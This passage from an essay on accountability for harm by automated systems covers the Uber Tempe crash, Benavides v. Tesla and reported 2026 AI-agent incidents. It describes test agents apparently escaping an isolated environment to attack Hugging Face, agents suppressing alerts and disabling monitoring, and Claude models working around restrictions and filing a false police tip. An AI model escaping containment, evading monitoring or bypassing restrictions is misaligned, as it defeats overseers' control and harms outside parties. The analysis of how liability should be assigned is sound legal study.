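It matters who controls the log, because that party may also have to answer for the harm. The developer can record how the model and its software worked, while the deployer knows what instructions and permissions it gave the agent. If only the developer has the complete log, the collaborator and the leader both depend on a company with an interest in the result. A university could ask in its contract for its own copy, in a format an outside investigator can read without the developer's help. Crash investigators similarly need access to a car's data recorder.

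Some companies may prefer to record little. Hu and colleagues argue that when many companies supply tools for agents, each pays the full cost of testing how the tools work together but receives only part of the benefit. Logs can also help a claimant prove carelessness, although the EU's presumptions of defect make it risky for a developer to withhold logs or fail to keep required ones. Careful people have a reason to keep records, since a leader who checked an agent's sent mail every week will struggle to prove it without them.

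## Reports of real incidents with driving systems and AI agents

Courts and investigators have dealt with partly automated cars for longer than with AI agents. After a fatal crash there are usually recordings, and relatives who want an explanation, and in the United States a federal agency may investigate for more than a year. Incidents with AI agents are less well documented. Much of the information comes from the companies that ran the agents or from officials who are suing those companies, so it is often unclear which claims will prove true.

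### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. An Uber employee, called a vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used the car's recordings to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision.

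| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Drives at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the woman, but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | Also classifies her as an unknown object and as a cyclist, and never predicts her path correctly | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a crash is imminent, and leaves it to the operator to act | Still looking down |
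| About 1 second | No emergency braking | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | No emergency braking | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator had a clear view of her from the moment the system detected her, about 350 feet away, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The operator's duty was clear, because Uber forbade operators to use their phones and had trained them to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that controlled the driving system. But the tablet had logged no interaction around the time of the crash, a camera inside the car had filmed her looking towards where she had put her phone, and her account with a video service had been streaming a television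 show for the whole trip.

Uber had duties as the developer of the driving system and as the company that put it on the road. As developer, it knew this type of harm was possible. Its training taught operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they met such people routinely. But until Uber changed it after the crash, the software could not predict that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might be about to cross.

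Uber's engineers had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. But they did not fully replace what they had switched off. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and Volvo had an interest in the result, so the true benefit may have been smaller. By December 2018, Uber and Volvo had found a way to run both systems together, which suggests that this had been feasible before the crash.

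As deployer, Uber was responsible for making sure its operators watched the road. In autumn 2017 it went from two people in each car to one, partly to run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers seldom looked at the videos unless somebody had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed half of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's videos. Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months before the crash.

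Uber failed at what Goodin calls seeing to it that something is so. It had set up a way to check its operators, and the results had given it reason for concern, but it rarely ran the checks. It also had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times under automatic control, and the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of this complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient supervision of the testing.

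The NTSB investigates crashes to prevent future ones, not to assign blame, so "probable cause" and "contributing" are not findings of fault. Federal law bars people from using its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with relatives of the dead woman. It also stopped its tests for nine months, then resumed them at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Each car carried two people and had a camera system that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

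This outcome seems lopsided, but it is much easier to prove that one person was watching a show than to prove a crime when a series of managers each made a decision that looked defensible, such as buying a tablet that let one person do the work of two. The operator's fault does not reduce Uber's, however. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and Volvo's braking might have done so too. If either safeguard would have been enough, both omissions get the highest score on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

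### Recorders that log who was in control

Most modern cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. This data may show that the car did not brake, but not whether a person or the software was supposed to brake. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, in force since 2021, therefore requires a second kind of recorder. It logs each time the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or is overridden by the driver's steering or braking.

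In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB compared Uber's log of what its system detected and did with data from the Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which had separately stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data about the car's movements. The two sources were consistent. A mail agent's log also needs this kind of independent check. The module that would have recorded the Volvo's emergency braking had no data, because Uber's system had switched that braking off.

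Teslas send some of their data to the company after a crash. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University explains that these data include whether Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on.

A record of who was in control is not enough to determine who was responsible. The software was driving in Tempe, but the operator still had a duty to watch the road. If a car returned control to its driver one second before a crash, the log would correctly show a human in control at impact, even though no human could have acted in time. Investigators therefore need the sequence of events and the warnings before the handover. They also need separate records of the person's and the system's inputs, because both can control a car at the same time, as happened in Florida a year after the Tempe crash.

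### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a vehicle parked off the road. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the parked vehicle. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

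McGee had a duty to watch the road whether or not Autopilot was on, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had. He settled with Angulo and the Benavides family. They also sued Tesla, whose duty was to sell a reasonably safe car with adequate warnings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that they said the car should have had:

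- a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, which would have ruled out this road;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention; and
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

Tesla had usually won such cases by blaming the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla blameless. *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victim was a third party. Benavides and Angulo had not chosen Autopilot, ignored its warnings or agreed to its terms, so Tesla could not hold the driver's carelessness against them and could argue only that it was the whole cause of the crash.

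The jury disagreed in August 2025, finding McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, 2025). It put Angulo's loss at $70 million, of which Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the rest of the award.

| | Whole loss | What Tesla must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | About $59 million (implied by Tesla's share) | $19.5 million |
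| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | Not applicable | $200 million |
| Total | | About $243 million |

The percentages therefore determined less than a fifth of the sum. The rest was punitive damages, which the jury did not divide between Tesla and McGee.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and had never read the owner's manual. Tesla added that no car sold in 2019 had all the features the plaintiffs wanted, and that none could have prevented a crash at that speed. The Chamber of Commerce points out that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for hazards that do not exist and be hit from behind.

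That last point is a real drawback, and Florida law does tell juries to consider the state of the art at the time a product was made. The argument from other companies' cars is weaker. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. It is also hard to know what the missing features would have changed. If Autopilot had not worked on that road, McGee might have watched the road more carefully, or he might have reached for the phone anyway.

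### The missing crash data

Much of the trial concerned what Tesla did after the crash. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes a "collision snapshot" that the car sent to Tesla's servers almost immediately. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where an employee gave him a drive and told him the data on it was corrupted.

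For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 their lawyers recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker, who found the data within minutes on a copy of the car's Autopilot computer. He also confirmed that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably deleted the central copy, though Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

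Both sides thought the recovered data helped them. The data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, while planning a path straight through the place where the couple stood. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in about 1.9 seconds. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer said McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been looking. Both claims can be true, because a driver who is watching can see the end of a road well before a car's software reacts to what is beyond it.

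Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it. She also ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages. According to Tesla, however, she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that this handling showed the company knew it was at fault, and one of the plaintiffs' experts told the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

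Juries do not give reasons, so we cannot tell whether the expert was right. If she was, the jury punished Tesla partly for how it responded to the crash, not only for how it designed the car. Failing to give an honest account is wrong in itself, but it is poor evidence that a car was badly designed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive handles this problem more neatly. When a developer fails to disclose evidence, courts presume that the product was defective, and the developer can rebut that presumption.

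Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for Florida and neighbouring states, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the case as pending. The punitive award looks like the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Tesla argues that a Florida appeals court ruled out such damages in a nearly identical case, and that state law would in any event cap them at three times Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, or about $128 million.

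### The attack on Hugging Face

The Florida crash involved a driver, a car maker and two bystanders in separate roles, but in the best-known incident with AI agents, one company filled nearly all the roles. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on the models got out and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, because it had built the models, set their tasks and chosen their limits, without a request from any customer.

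The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test.

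OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The agents had left tens of thousands of messages and files, which investigators later used to work out what had happened. So OpenAI had a record but did not read it in time, much as Uber had videos of its operators. Keeping a log makes it possible to answer for an incident afterwards, but the log can help prevent one only if a person or another program checks it while the agents work.

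Hugging Face, the victim, was also in an unusual position because it was not using the agents that attacked it and could not have set their permissions or inspected their logs. By contrast, the collaborator whose manuscript leaked had at least chosen to send it to the research leader.

### California's complaint and OpenAI's reply

Soon after the attack, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the company as having "released" an experimental model, but California's complaint describes agents that should have stayed in OpenAI's research environment. This difference could matter in court because product liability usually covers only products that a company sells or distributes.

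*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state claims that OpenAI's practices are a *public nuisance*, which roughly means something that endangers or obstructs a whole community and not just one neighbour. It also claims *unfair competition*, which under California law includes misleading the public. The state makes its allegations on "information and belief", meaning that it thinks they are true but does not know at first hand. No court has yet tested them.

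OpenAI's reply comes mostly from a statement by its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

| Subject | What California alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | The attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment | The incident was "unprecedented", and every major AI lab has identified the same challenge |
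| Oversight | OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before, that agents had escaped | It has strengthened its safeguards since the attack |
| Other incidents | OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents over 80 times during testing | It has created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals |
| Openness | OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents | It has published detailed technical and independent reports, and has worked constructively with the state |

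An incident can be both "unprecedented" and "entirely foreseeable", because a reasonable developer could expect a type of harm that has not happened before. California says that OpenAI has been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI's point about other labs suggests that it was no worse than its competitors, but OpenAI could foresee a risk that every major lab has identified.

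That does not prove that OpenAI was careless, because a company may foresee a risk and take proper precautions that still fail. California says that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards while experimenting, but some tests of dangerous abilities may be impossible with all the usual safeguards on. It matters more whether the test environment and the monitoring were good enough to make up for any missing safeguards. A judge who already knows that the agents escaped will have to guard against hindsight when deciding this, which the students who judged the flooded bakery did not do.

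The figure of 80 losses of control is hard to interpret because the complaint's introduction does not give their dates or define a loss of control. If OpenAI knew of many of them before July, they are strong evidence that it should have expected something like the attack. If it found most of them later by searching old logs, they are better evidence that its monitoring was poor. The incidents may also range from serious break-ins to an agent visiting a website it should not have. California says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents, so OpenAI may have caused at least some of this uncertainty.

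The claim that OpenAI misled the public may be easier to judge. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. A court can use those assurances as the standard and compare them with what the company's records show about who was watching, without estimating any probability.

Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own publications. Boone notes that Attorney General Rob Bonta cites OpenAI's early October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This fits Ramakrishnan's warning that lawsuits could discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since other developers may conclude that it is safer not to publish. But a developer that stayed silent would have looked worse if the facts had come out some other way, as Tesla's experience with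 the crash data suggests.

Although California sued over past events, it mostly wants to change what OpenAI does next. It seeks a court order requiring the company to change its practices, as well as civil penalties and any profits from the practices it objects to. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for compensation. If California wins, a judge may have to decide in detail how OpenAI should contain and monitor its agents, much as regulators would under the bills before Congress. OpenAI's complaint that the suit "appears to single out" one company is strongest on this point, because such an order would bind no other developer.

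The complaint also does not treat the agents as culprits. It describes the incident as "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. OpenAI's phrase, "misaligned model activity", links the company less directly to the act, but in the statement Boone quotes, OpenAI does not argue that the agents should be held responsible in its place.

### Anthropic's disclosure and a false police tip

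Anthropic reported a less serious set of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). While the company was testing or using its Claude models, the models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model encountered a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

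One case is a good test of what people expect when almost no harm has occurred. In July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (October 2026) report that the tip was marked as spam. It therefore probably wasted little police time, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

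A tip that went into a spam folder would be hard to sue over, but the police still thought that Anthropic owed them a prompt explanation. Their complaint fits Kiener's view that being answerable does not depend on owing compensation. It also points to an easily overlooked duty, because if the tip had been more convincing, detectives could have spent two months on a false lead while the only company able to correct it did not know about it.

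Anthropic and OpenAI each developed and deployed their own agents, which makes these cases simpler than most. Neither company could blame a customer for giving an agent too much access, and each held the records of both the model and its instructions. When one company develops an agent and another deploys it, the evidence is split between them, as in *Moffatt*, where the chatbot's developer was not a party to the case.

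### How often such harm occurs, and what would have stopped it

Incidents become public because somebody has died, a victim has noticed an intrusion, or a company has decided to disclose them, and these reasons have little to do with how common the incidents are. Lists of incidents will not include a student who quietly loses supervision because an agent keeps declining meetings, or most of the cases in which a safeguard worked.

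Even a full count of failures would need to be compared with the number of times an agent or a car could have failed. Eighty losses of control in 10,000 test runs would be an alarming rate of nearly one in a hundred, but eighty in 100 million runs would be less than one in a million. The count of 18 Uber operators who broke the phone rule may also be far too low, because it includes only those whom managers caught with infrequent checks.

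The court in *Benavides* faced this problem when the plaintiffs brought up other crashes involving Autopilot. Judge Bloom let the jury hear about some of them, but told jurors not to infer that a defect had caused those crashes or that their circumstances were similar. The jury could use them only to decide what Tesla had known. That limit seems sensible, because a handful of earlier cases may be enough to put a company on notice that it should investigate a danger while revealing very little about how large the danger is.

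It is just as difficult to learn from one case what would have prevented it. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash came closest to showing this, because it changed one safeguard and kept most of the other facts the same. Uber also ran a simulation after the crash and reported that newer software would have braked more than four seconds before impact. But the engineers who wrote that software already knew how the woman had died, and a system that can avoid one known crash may still fail to avoid a different one. To find out whether a second operator in each car or a stricter test environment reduces harm, researchers would have to compare many trips or test runs with the safeguard to many without it.
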